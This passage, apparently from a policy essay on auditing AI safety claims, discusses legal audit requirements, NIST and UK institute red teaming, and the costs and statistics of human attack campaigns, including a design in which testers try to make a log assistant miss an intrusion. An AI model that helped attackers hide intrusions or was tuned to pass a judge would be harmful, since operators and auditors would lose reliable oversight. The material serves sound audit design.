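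To keep the audit independent, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

However, this is a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The audit section doesn't specify a number of attack trials or require adaptive attackers or positive controls. It is also unclear whether "materials" includes the live model. A developer could therefore pass by following a framework that relies on a weak benchmark. The law's focus is also narrow. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious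 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a hidden intrusion at one company would rarely qualify.

The law allows better tests. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, and auditors must report their methods. Summaries of risk assessments must also be machine-readable so that others can verify claims about the model. Kaur's template would suit that purpose, and a regulator could recommend it without a change in the law.

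NIST and the UK AI Security Institute have less direct influence on how developers design their tests. NIST defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, a definition that does not specify how many trials to run or which attackers to use. However, NIST also warns that results apply to a particular moment, which supports repeating the audit. The UK institute evaluates models itself. Kaur judges that its programme does more to test whether safety extends to new attacks than to provide enough trials or representative inputs.

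### Cost, access and confidentiality

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale human testing is expensive. At an assumed $100 an hour, 59 eight-hour campaigns would cost about $47,000 before controls, labelling and model fees. Lowering the bound from 5% to 1% would take 299 campaigns and about $239,000. A large developer with a risky product could afford this, but it would be unreasonable for a small company with a recipe chatbot. For very rare harms, no realistic number of campaigns would be enough.

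Lack of access can make an audit impossible, whatever its budget. External evaluators often get only limited access to a model, and the developer controls whether they can switch safeguards off one at a time. MLCommons restricted version 1.0 to open models, partly because the terms of closed services may forbid attacks and partly to keep its prompts out of other companies' records. Even so, it lost two of its ten chosen models when the hosting company changed what it offered. An auditor therefore needs a written agreement that covers the model version, the safeguards, the number of queries and protection from account bans.

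Auditors have good reason to withhold attack texts, which could help criminals, and details of the judge, which could help a developer tune its model to pass. Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but keep the attacks and the judge's configuration for authorised reviewers. Illinois lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. These concerns don't normally justify leaving out the number of trials, the number of successes or the trial unit, since an attacker learns almost nothing from "0 of 59 campaigns".

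A company that can't afford the full audit can narrow its claim instead of weakening the test. For the log assistant, it could choose one harm (missing an intrusion) and recruit 29 people from one pool for two hours each. They would attack the live assistant through test accounts with its usual defences on, and ten more would attack a control model with a known weakness. People could read every result, so the audit wouldn't need an automated judge. The labour would take 78 hours, or $7,800 at the same rate.

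If most of the attacks on the control succeed and none of the 29 on the assistant do, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of similar people could hide an intrusion from this version in two hours. That result wouldn't cover more skilled attackers, longer campaigns, other harms or the next version. It probably wouldn't justify leaving the assistant unsupervised overnight, but it could support using it while an analyst checks the original logs.
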